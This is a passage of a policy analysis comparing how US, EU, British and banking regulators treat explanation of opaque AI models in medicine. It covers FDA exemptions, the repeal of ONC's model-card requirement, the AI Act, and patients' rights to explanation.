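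The FDA also considers how much time a doctor has to act. A doctor can't review the basis of an alert about a patient who may die within minutes, and may follow it without checking. The FDA therefore generally treats software for such urgent decisions as a medical device, even if a doctor with more time could check its advice.

Software that analyses medical images is a device no matter how well its developer explains it. The mammogram network that gave a score of 91 would not qualify for the exemption even with a perfectly faithful heat map, and neither would an interpretable network that did the same job. But a points system might qualify if the radiologist looked at the mammogram and typed in "visible mass" and "dense tissue", because the software itself would not analyse the image.

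In effect, the exemption lets some developers explain their software instead of proving to the FDA that it works. Suppose a readable score identifies 70% of the pneumonia patients who will become seriously ill, and an opaque model identifies 80%. The opaque model's developer would have to give the FDA evidence that it works, while the readable score could go on sale without any FDA review of its accuracy. The score's developer would normally decide whether it qualified for the exemption.

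That is reasonable only if doctors catch enough of the readable score's errors. Sarah Jabbour's experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do, since heat maps that plainly showed a biased model's mistake did not clearly help clinicians avoid it. But a doctor can check a written guideline more easily than a heat map, so the result may not apply to the simplest exempt software.

### What the maker of an opaque device must show

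The FDA requires the manufacturer of an opaque device to show that it is safe and effective for its stated purpose or, more often, that it is as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. The FDA does not require that anyone be able to follow the device's computation.

For example, federal rules for software that helps radiologists detect and diagnose abnormalities require the manufacturer to describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs, main components and limits. The manufacturer must also test, under a plan fixed in advance, how the software performs alone and whether it improves radiologists' readings. The label must state which patients and users the software is for, when it may fail, and how it performed in testing, with results broken down by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment.

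A radiologist using the mammogram network would therefore get something like a model card, but no explanation of why one woman scored 91. This is close to what Alex London proposed, although London wanted trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients, whereas the FDA can accept tests on stored images. The manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates, so that planned changes don't each need a new application.

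In January 2025, two weeks before a change of administration, the FDA published draft guidance on devices that use AI. It recommended that manufacturers describe the model and its data, report performance for different groups of patients, and explain how they would monitor the device after sale. FDA guidance does not bind companies, but the draft suggested model cards for devices, and included a sample, in the same month that ONC's requirement for patient-record software took effect.

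### Thirty-one facts about a model

ONC, like the FDA, is part of the Department of Health and Human Services. Its certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. In a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta cites ONC's report that nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals and about three-quarters of office-based doctors use certified software. A rule for certified products therefore affects most of American medicine.

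ONC published its explanation requirement in January 2024, in a rule called HTI-1. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog essay on the rule's repeal, the attributes covered the tool's developer and funder, purpose, intended patients, training data, known risks, validation performance and maintenance plans. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that some users had to be able to edit the entries, and that developers had to disclose publicly how they managed risks.

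The source attributes were a general explanation. Developers could keep using opaque models, and they did not have to give reasons for individual predictions.

ONC reasoned that if hospitals could compare predictive tools, they would choose more accurate ones. It estimated that for sepsis alone, using more sensitive models would save up to $3 billion over ten years. To produce those savings, hospitals would have to read the information, have a better model available, switch to it, and treat patients earlier because of it.

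### Why ONC changed its mind

In December 2025 ONC, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed removing the source attributes and the risk-management duties, along with many unrelated requirements. The office gave four practical reasons in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5. Developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. The expected benefits had not appeared. Companies outside the certification programme could sell similar AI tools without meeting the same requirements. Developers also said the work was holding back innovation.

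The office also had a political reason. President Trump had revoked the executive order on AI safety that ONC cited when it adopted the requirement, and a new order required agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Bonta replied that an executive order can't by itself justify changing a regulation, because federal law requires agencies to give adequate reasons.

Bonta's strongest evidence came from California hospitals. In 2022 the attorney general's office began asking them how they handled racial bias in commercial software. Many said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased, and they generally knew little about how vendors had built their models. Some had removed race from the data but reported no check on whether that reduced bias. This is good evidence that hospitals lacked information, but the inquiry began more than two years before the source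 attributes became available, so it can't show whether the attributes met that need.

Bonta also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents called transparency important. People who join such a group probably care about transparency more than most, and those who want information may not use it. Still, 36 health systems later adopted the coalition's own voluntary model cards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody wants them.

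Both sides have a point about the unequal treatment of companies. A company that must document its sepsis model is at a disadvantage if a competitor doesn't have to, and ONC has no power over companies that don't seek certification. Bonta answers that certification influences the whole industry, and that ONC should not lower its standard to match the least regulated products.

The letter also cites the program that used cost as a stand-in for need. That case is weaker evidence for model cards, because a card's readers would have learned only that the program predicted cost, and few people had found that alarming.

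### What the change saves

ASTP/ONC estimated the saving from the decision-support change separately from the rest of its proposal. It started with the hours HTI-1 had allowed for building the decision-support features and assumed that yearly upkeep took 12% of that time. Removing the requirements would save 80% of the upkeep, plus the time spent updating the source attributes and managing risks. The table shows the calculation.

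| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to build the features, per product | 2,200 | 4,600 |
| Yearly upkeep saved (80% of 12%) | 211 | 442 |
| Yearly hours updating source attributes | 0 | 1,085 |
| Yearly hours on risk management | 0 | 285 |
| Total hours saved per product each year | 211 | 1,812 |
| Total hours saved for 232 products | 48,952 | 420,384 |
| Yearly saving at $139 an hour | $6.8 million | $58.4 million |

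The high estimate is almost nine times the low one, mostly because of the time spent updating information. That time depends on how many predictive tools a developer supplies, since each has its own attributes to keep current and a developer with no tools has nothing to update. The high estimate applies the heaviest workload to all 232 products, so the true saving is probably well below it. Both estimates also combine source attributes with risk management, so the cost of explanation alone is lower still.

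The saving doesn't include the original cost of building the features. At the same hourly rate, 2,200 to 4,600 hours for each of 232 products comes to about $71 million to $148 million. Developers with certified products had already done that work, and repealing the requirement can't recover what they spent.

These figures are much smaller than the $1.55 billion that news reports give for the final rule. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that this total covers all the rule's changes and is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely, with future savings discounted at 7% a year. Valued the same way, the proposal's estimate for the decision-support change would be worth about $97 million to $835 million.

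The proposal's saving of $3 billion over ten years averages $300 million a year. The requirement would therefore have been worth its upkeep if it had produced between about 2% and 20% of the highest benefit ONC had once estimated for sepsis, even with no benefit for any other disease. To justify removing it on cost alone, ONC needed to show that the benefit was no more than a small fraction of what it had projected.

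ASTP/ONC treated the lost benefit as zero. The only cost it counted for the whole proposal was $284,132 for companies and medical associations to read the rule. It did not count the time hospitals might spend getting the same information elsewhere. If 4,000 hospitals each spent 12 extra hours a year questioning vendors, that would offset almost all the hours saved in the low estimate. Offsetting the high estimate would take about 105 hours per hospital.

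The savings would also go to developers, which ASTP/ONC assumed would invest them in new technology instead of cutting prices. Hospitals would lose the information immediately and might benefit only later, if the products improved.

### Does no evidence of use mean no value?

ASTP/ONC wrote that it had no public evidence of "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" opening, recording or changing a source attribute. It also knew of no public evidence that the requirement had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that it had been wrong to believe the information was valuable.

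How much this lack of public evidence tells us depends on how likely evidence was to appear if people were using the information. Suppose an official initially thinks there is a 50% chance that hospitals make real use of the attributes, and a 90% chance that, even if they do, nobody publishes anything about it within a year. Finding no public evidence after a year should then lower the official's estimate only to 47%. If the official instead commissioned a survey that would detect real use 90% of the time, and it found none, the estimate should fall to about 9%.

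The situation seems closer to the first case. A hospital committee that reads a model card and rejects a product has little reason to publish its decision, and records of who opened a screen normally stay with the hospital or its vendor. To support its claim about clinicians, ASTP/ONC cited an April 2025 letter from an association of software developers, not a survey of hospitals or a count of how often people opened the entries. The association sent the letter less than four months after the requirement took effect. Its members see how customers use their products, but they also pay to keep the entries up to date.

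A year is also a short time for the expected benefits to appear. Hospitals don't replace their patient-record systems every year, and the $3 billion estimate covered ten years. Even a hospital that read the attributes in January 2025 and decided to change its sepsis model might have had no results to publish by December.

ONC may still be right about busy clinicians. The radiologists in the German screening study would have had little time to read about training data. Many organisations also kept using the first Epic sepsis model for months after the attributes became available, so better information did not quickly lead them to abandon a weak product.

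But Nonalgorithmic argues that the real audience for the cards was the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety, and reports that some public comments made the same point. A buyer might read a card once and affect the care of thousands of patients, so the number of clinicians who open it during a shift would be a poor measure of its value.

A card can be useful even if hardly anyone reads it. A company that must state whether it has tested its model at other hospitals may run the test to avoid writing "no". After a patient is harmed, investigators can compare the card with what happened. These benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured them for source attributes either.

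ASTP/ONC also demanded stronger evidence of benefits than of costs. It knew of no published research on the annual cost of maintaining a certification, so it developed its own way to estimate it, relying partly on feedback from developers and others affected. That is reasonable when data are scarce. Taking the same approach to benefits would have meant asking hospitals what they did with the information.

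An agency should not keep a costly rule forever in the hope that benefits will appear, and nobody had confirmed the $3 billion in benefits projected for HTI-1. ONC could have tested that projection at modest expense. Only 183 developers had products with the decision-support features, so ONC could have asked them how often users opened the attributes, and asked a sample of hospitals whether the information had changed a purchase. Waiting another year for the answers would have cost developers $6.8 million to $58.4 million, by ASTP/ONC's estimate.

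ASTP/ONC could also have made the requirement cheaper to meet. Bonta suggested revising model cards that clinicians find hard to use. If buyers are the main readers, developers could publish a card on a website instead of building it into the screens that doctors use. ASTP/ONC proposed a similar compromise for another part of the same rule, which required certified software to support predictive tools that used any item in a standard set of patient data, including telephone numbers. The office suggested limiting this to items that such tools were likely to need.

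### The final rule and what remains

ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on October 26, 2026. Most of it takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress on whether the department followed the required procedure. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC scaled back its original plan considerably. It had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that it removed 14 and revised seven. But ONC kept in full its plan to drop the requirements for source attributes and risk management.

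The EHR Association (2026), the developers' group whose letter ASTP/ONC had cited, welcomed several of the changes. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed removing the model cards. ONC acknowledged that transparency had value, but replied that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the burden discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination.

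That rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability. Bonta points out that providers, who remain responsible for avoiding discrimination, will find this harder if developers no longer have to disclose how they built a tool.

A hospital can still ask in its contract for the 31 attributes, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again after each update. A large hospital group might get them easily, but a small clinic may have to accept whatever the vendor offers. Hospitals will also have to monitor results themselves. Nonalgorithmic cites a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, but 84% were approved after human review. Those figures concern payment, not diagnosis,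 but they show how a record of human corrections can reveal what a description of the model might not.

A developer that wants its software to be exempt from FDA review must let doctors independently review the basis of the software's advice, so it still has a reason to explain at least some of its tools. Nonalgorithmic overlooks this condition when it says that the discrimination rule is now the only federal safeguard for many tools in patient records, because they also fall outside FDA review.

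If, as ONC argues in its case for dropping source attributes, most clinicians lack the time or training to use a description of a model, they may not review the basis of its advice either. The law requires only that they be able to, so software can qualify for that exemption even if no doctor ever checks it. A doctor can compare a patient's temperature with a guideline in seconds but may need much longer to judge whether a training dataset was suitable. The FDA's approach is therefore more convincing for simple advice that doctors can check as they work than for advice whose "basis" is a long description they would have to study.

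## How do European, British and banking regulators strike the balance?

Like US regulators, EU and British regulators allow opaque diagnostic models, and neither clearly requires reasons for each output. From August 2028, the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024, will require the makers of most diagnostic AI to give hospitals enough information to interpret its outputs and oversee its use. Britain's medicines regulator has published advice on explanation, but it is not formal policy. The most explicit plan for trading explanation against performance comes from banking and is still a proposal.

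### What the AI Act requires of a diagnostic system

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a law firm's note, explains that an AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Most diagnostic software needs such an assessment, and manufacturers can certify only some low-risk devices themselves. Opacity does not affect the classification, so an interpretable mammogram network would be subject to the same duties as the one that gave a score of 91. The US, by contrast, exempts some software because doctors can check its advice.

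Article 13, whose current text is set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers information for "deployers", the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals. The manufacturer must make the system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. It must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could lower it, and any known risks to health. When appropriate, the instructions must describe how well the system works for particular groups of patients and what data the developers used. They must also list any changes the manufacturer planned in advance.

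Most of this would fit on a model card. One item comes closer to a per-decision explanation. It requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. The instructions have to cover a heat map if the mammogram network produces one, but this item doesn't clearly oblige the manufacturer to add that feature.

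The general duty is more open to argument because the Act does not define "interpret". A radiologist might interpret a score above the hospital's threshold by knowing that about one in nine women with such a score has cancer. Or interpretation might require knowing which part of the image raised the score. The contents of the instructions favour the first reading, since nearly all of them describe the system in general, but a court could adopt the second.

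Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The staff responsible must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The manufacturer can build the oversight measures into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out.

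Article 14 does not require reasons for each output either. It requires manufacturers to take account of available interpretation tools, but does not require that any exist. When a system identifies people from biometric data such as their faces, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no equally concrete rule for diagnosis.

The right to overrule a system does little for a radiologist who can't tell when it is wrong. In Sarah Jabbour's experiment, biased models made clinicians less accurate even when heat maps showed the bias. A manufacturer might comply with much of Article 14 by training users and warning them about automation bias, without making them any better at spotting errors. The performance figures required by Article 13 may help more in practice, since a radiologist can use them to see which kinds of patients the network often gets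 wrong.

The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), official guidance on how the Act fits with device law, uses broader language. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, it describes the two sets of rules as jointly ensuring that AI devices are transparent and explainable. Guidance can influence how regulators read Articles 13 and 14, but it can't add a duty to give reasons for each output.

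### Later dates and a possible exemption

The European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. For AI in medical devices, it moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. For stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, the new date is December 2, 2027. The law attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities that were not ready in time.

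Older products may escape the duties for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This could tempt manufacturers to postpone improvements. The delay could harm patients if an update like the newer version of Transpara, which gave its top score to more of the cancers found at screening, counted as a significant change.

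The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 14 but created a way to limit them. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws, including device law, already protect people at least as well as particular duties in the AI Act. It can then limit those duties, provided that overall protection does not fall. Manufacturers might therefore duplicate less paperwork, while hospitals should still receive equally useful information.

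Device companies wanted more than this. MedTech Europe complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that they had asked to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. The Omnibus allowed a similar arrangement for machinery makers but not for device makers.

A separate revision of device law may still exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December 2025, would move the devices to a different part of the Act's list of products. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* explains that this move would create the exemption, and that Articles 13 and 14 would no longer apply to devices directly. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal.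 According to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), the full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026. The Council also has to agree, so the duties are unchanged for now.

Organisations that test devices disagree about how much such a move would matter. Team-NB, an association of assessment bodies, argues in *Artificial intelligence* that the move discussed during the Omnibus negotiations would have left developers with the same requirements, because lawmakers would have transferred them into device law. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable. The move would be harmless if device law took over the content of Articles 13 and 14 in time;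 otherwise, hospitals would lose information. For machinery, the Omnibus obliges the Commission to write the AI requirements into the sector's own rules by August 2028, and hospitals would be safer with the same guarantee for devices.

### What compliance might cost in Europe

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that sparing manufacturers a double assessment saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in its first year. Device makers did not get this relief. The figure is an upper limit from a trade group that wanted devices exempted too. It covers all duplicated duties, so explanation alone would cost less.

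Even so, a fixed cost of that size would be a heavy burden for a small developer. Spread over a million scans, €600,000 is 60 cents per scan, but over 20,000 scans it is €30. The amended Act eases this burden somewhat by letting device makers prepare one set of technical documents for both laws and letting smaller companies use a simplified form.

### What Britain's regulator has learned

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works with companies through its AI Airlock programme to see how well current rules suit AI devices. The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and included a workshop on explanation for experts from the health service, government, universities and industry. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* summarises the discussion and states that it is not formal policy.

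The participants agreed that different people need different explanations. They thought general explanations would suit regulators, while explanations of individual cases would be more useful to clinicians. Too much detail could overwhelm a clinician and lower confidence, and too little could lead to blind trust. They favoured a short summary that users could expand. They also suggested a standard template for "explainability statements", which are plain written accounts of how a system makes decisions.

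The MHRA's earlier work identified three problems with explainable AI. Explanation methods often add another layer to interpret instead of showing how the model works, and many explanations are too unclear or too lacking in detail to help. The agency also called it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy. The experiments with heat maps support the first two criticisms. The third is a fair warning against assuming a trade-off, but developers still have to check for one, because AsymMirai, the interpretable mammogram model, was measurably less accurate than the opaque Mirai.

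One of the pilot's products, OncoFlow, suggests cancer treatments. One model extracts facts from a patient's records, and another matches them with sources such as treatment guidelines and clinical trials. The system shows the steps that led to each suggestion, so a doctor can check whether it extracted the tumour's stage correctly and whether the guideline recommends the treatment. This is much easier than checking a mammogram score, because the records and guidelines exist outside the model.

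Participants worried more about what OncoFlow might leave out. A patient's home life or wishes can determine which treatment is best, but may never appear in the records. Participants wanted the system to make gaps in its sources clear. This kind of explanation is useful and easy to provide, since a developer can list the information a model never received without understanding how the model works.

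The workshop report also cites a standard on the risks of machine learning in medical devices. When a model cannot be fully explained, the standard advises manufacturers to justify the opacity and reduce the risk in other ways. The MHRA's summary does not mention any condition that the opaque model outperform a simpler one.

All this is expert opinion. The workshop did not measure whether explainability statements or layered displays improve clinicians' decisions, and its participants called for careful testing with users. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) describes a second phase, which covered seven more technologies and ended in March 2026. In September the agency published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a set of recommendations for a future framework that are not binding on manufacturers.

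### A waiver for opaque models in banking

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to calculate how much capital they need in case loans go bad. Supervisors generally expect banks to be able to explain the models they use for important decisions. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) argues that banks would struggle to meet these expectations with neural networks if supervisors applied them strictly. The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, published the paper, but it gives only its authors' views and no regulator has to follow it.

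Two of their examples would be familiar in medicine. Capital rules require a model's estimates to be "plausible and intuitive", but an AI system's estimate can be unintuitive and still be more accurate, just as a high score for a normal-looking mammogram can be right. Supervisors also apply their requirements most strictly to the riskiest models, and a model can be rated riskier because it is hard to explain, so the models that are hardest to explain can face the strictest explanation requirements.

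Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose first ranking uses by risk. A tool that searches a bank's internal documents would need less explanation than a model that refuses mortgages. The bank would set a standard of explanation for each important use. It could meet that standard with an interpretable model or a combination of post hoc methods, since one method alone may not give people enough information.

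A bank that preferred a complex model would then have to justify it by comparing its performance with that of simpler models across scenarios with substantially different inputs. For instance, a complex model that predicts unpaid loans might outperform a simple formula on data from a boom but do no better on data from a recession.

Supervisors could grant a waiver for a complex model that still fell short of the standard of explanation if it performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models and the shortfall was limited. They would also consider how risky the use was.

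In return, the bank would have to add safeguards. It would frequently test whether the model gives stable and repeatable results, sometimes with outside help, and keep monitoring its outputs. It might also need tighter data controls and more human oversight. An automatic "circuit breaker" could halt the model in extreme or unexpected conditions. Where errors could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as it found a relevant flaw.

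Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that calculate capital. They suggest supervisors could allow opaque models only for certain kinds of risk, or set a strict "output floor". Suppose the standard formula requires €100 million of capital, the bank's AI model estimates €60 million, and the floor is 80% of the standard figure. The bank must then hold €80 million, so even if the model is badly wrong for reasons nobody understands, it can lower the requirement by no more than €20 million.

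The weakest part of the plan is the condition that the shortfall in explanation be limited. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete, so it is unclear how a supervisor would measure the shortfall. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss legal commentary that is broadly favourable to the proposal, also advises caution about this idea. A strict reading of the condition would exclude large neural networks however well they performed. The waiver might then help moderately complex models, such as combinations of decision trees, but do little for the neural networks that analyse scans.

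### How the approaches compare

| Approach | What triggers the duty | Kind of explanation | What can substitute for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The AI device needs an outside assessment before sale | General information that lets the hospital interpret and oversee the system, including any explanation features it has | No waiver for better performance; the Commission may limit duties that device law already covers |
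| MHRA workshop (not formal policy) | A company offers AI as a medical device; the detail depends on the user | General for regulators, per-decision for clinicians, in plain language for patients | A justification for the opacity, plus other ways to reduce risk |
| Financial Stability Institute paper (authors' views) | The bank uses a model for an important decision; the standard rises with risk | An interpretable model or several post hoc methods | Clearly better performance and a limited shortfall, with testing, monitoring, output limits and readiness to stop |

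### Which banking safeguards would work in a hospital?

The duty to justify a complex model would transfer well to medicine. It resembles Cynthia Rudin's proposal that anyone introducing a black box should report how accurate interpretable methods are. The manufacturer would have to make the comparison, because a hospital rarely has the data or staff to build an interpretable model of its own. Mirai's developers could show that it is more accurate than AsymMirai, but a regulator following the banking proposal would also want both models tested on other populations.

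Hospitals usually buy their models from other companies, as some banks do, and banking guidelines differ widely on how to treat purchased models. The United Arab Emirates requires banks to treat a purchased model they do not fully understand as unfit for use. US guidance lets banks rely more on comparing the model with others and checking how its outputs respond to changed inputs. Applied to medicine, the Emirati rule would exclude nearly every commercial neural network. The US approach is more practical for hospitals, which can test a product on their own patients without seeing inside it.

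A circuit breaker would catch some failures. The hypothetical network described earlier flagged 560 of 10,000 women at the hospital where its developers trained it. At that rate, a hospital screening 1,000 women a week should expect about 56 flags, and chance alone would rarely take the number below 34 or above 78. The hospital could suspend the network whenever the weekly count fell outside that range. At the second hospital, which would see about 104 flags a week, the breaker would almost certainly trip in the first week.

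But the breaker would respond only to the extra false alarms. The second hospital's lower sensitivity would lead it to flag only about one fewer cancer per week, too small a change to notice in the total. Some missed cancers would be discovered only when women developed symptoms a year or two later, so hospitals would still need to follow up patients' results.

To be ready to switch a model off, a programme also needs enough staff to do the model's work. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%. After such a cut, a programme that needed 200,000 readings a year would need 112,000. If it lost the AI for a month, its radiologists would have to do about 7,300 extra readings. A programme that had already reduced its staff might keep using a model it doubted because it had no alternative.

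The output floor may be the most useful idea for hospitals to borrow, but they would need a different version. A bank can hold extra money against a model's errors, but money can't make up for a missed cancer. A hospital could instead let an opaque model add a second look or an extra test, but never cancel one that a radiologist wants. The German screening alert works this way, since it appears only after the radiologist has found nothing suspicious. If the model failed, patients would still get ordinary screening, along with some false alarms. This protection would be weaker if radiologists read less carefully because they expected the alert to catch their mistakes.

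A strict floor would also eliminate most of AI's potential time savings. MASAI saved time by having only one radiologist read mammograms with low AI scores, which such a floor would forbid, and the trial still met its criterion for interval cancers. Regulators could start with a floor for a new opaque model and relax it once a large trial shows that patients are no worse off.

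## What explanation are patients entitled to, and what do they want?

EU law gives patients a right to an explanation mainly when software makes a decision without a doctor's real involvement, which is rare in diagnosis. Studies of public opinion find that most people value explanations, but many would accept an unexplained diagnosis if it were clearly more accurate. They also want a doctor to stay responsible.

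Suppose the woman whose mammogram scored 91 lives in the EU. Her radiologist saw nothing suspicious but ordered an MRI because of the score, and the MRI led to a diagnosis of breast cancer. She asks the hospital why the network gave her a 91.

### Her rights under data protection law

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions and about their likely consequences. Article 22 defines these as decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way.

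Article 22 also forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. The rule is stricter for health data, which organisations can use for these decisions only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. A hospital therefore can't let software diagnose its patients unsupervised unless it meets one of those two conditions.

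The radiologist in this case looked at the image, considered the score and chose to order a scan. The decision was not solely automated, so the woman probably has no right to an explanation of the network's logic. But a doctor's involvement has to be more than a formality. The law firm Arthur Cox describes a 2023 ruling, SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If the hospital told its radiologists to recall every woman who scored above 80, whatever they saw on the image, she could argue that the score was itself an automated decision. That argument would be harder to make in the German screening programme, where radiologists often rejected the alerts.

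A woman would have a much stronger claim if software had cleared her mammogram without any radiologist reading it and had missed a cancer.

The woman with the score of 91 can still ask for a copy of her personal data. The copy would probably include the score, since the Court has treated a person's credit profile as data they can request, but it would not include the reasons for the score.

These rules could change, because the European Commission has proposed revising Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft by EU governments appeared to drop the revision. On October 21, the governments agreed on a position on the wider data protection reform, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still need the European Parliament's agreement to change the law.

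### What a meaningful explanation has to contain

The leading case on Article 15(1)(h) began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Yet the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

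The Austrian court's expert thought the woman needed the personal data that had gone into her score, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the company had to give a woman a concise, plain-language explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. It also ruled that a company must explain its calculation even if it is complicated.

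If the same duty applied to the mammogram, the hospital could not refuse to explain the score because nobody fully understands neural networks, and it could not just print out the network's parameters. It might tell the woman that the network used only her image and her age, and that the score would have been 38 if one patch of tissue had looked like its surroundings. An unfaithful heat map would presumably not be enough, because it would not describe what the network "actually applied". However, the Court did not say how to test whether an explanation is faithful.

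A model card alone would probably not be enough either, because the Court said the right covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets are normally grounds for refusing a request. The maker of a diagnostic network therefore couldn't block a request just by declaring its inputs secret. But patients would usually ask the hospital, which may not have the information unless its contract obliges the manufacturer to supply it.

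### The AI Act's right to an explanation

A right in the AI Act seems to suit the woman better, because it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

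But Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, which deals with fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. Diagnostic software is usually classed as high-risk under medical device law instead. The July 2026 amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not extend Article 86 to medical devices or add diagnostic software to Annex III. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission had reviewed Annex III in May and found no immediate need to change it. The woman therefore appears to have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of her score.

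Some other healthcare software is on the list. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the examples of a system that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for preventive screening, such as mammograms, and invite them to it, and a tool that ranks patients in an emergency department but has no diagnostic function. A woman could therefore have a right to know why software had excluded her from breast screening, but not why software had given her mammogram a high score. The difference may arise because Annex III is mostly about access to services, while device law is about whether products are safe and work. But a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient at least as much as a missed invitation.

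The boundary may also be hard to draw in practice. RAPS reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, some emergency triage systems may be medical devices.

AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, points out that Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, for example through the GDPR. The table shows how the two laws would probably apply.

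| Situation | Explanation under the GDPR | Explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist weighs a score and orders a scan | Probably not | No |
| Diagnostic software clears a mammogram that no radiologist reads | Probably | No |
| Software rules that a woman is not eligible for screening, with no human review | Probably | Only if the GDPR does not provide it |
| A nurse uses a non-diagnostic tool to decide which emergency patient to see first | Depends on how strongly the nurse relies on the tool | Yes, if the GDPR does not provide it |

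Patients may have to wait until December 2, 2027 to use Article 86, when the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start to apply. Most of the Act has applied since August 2, 2026.

### Why a refused borrower in the US gets reasons

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, the lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

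The reasons can be short. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help, and the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice might list only "length of employment" and "amount owed on other loans". Even this can help applicants correct a mistake in their records or improve their chances next time.

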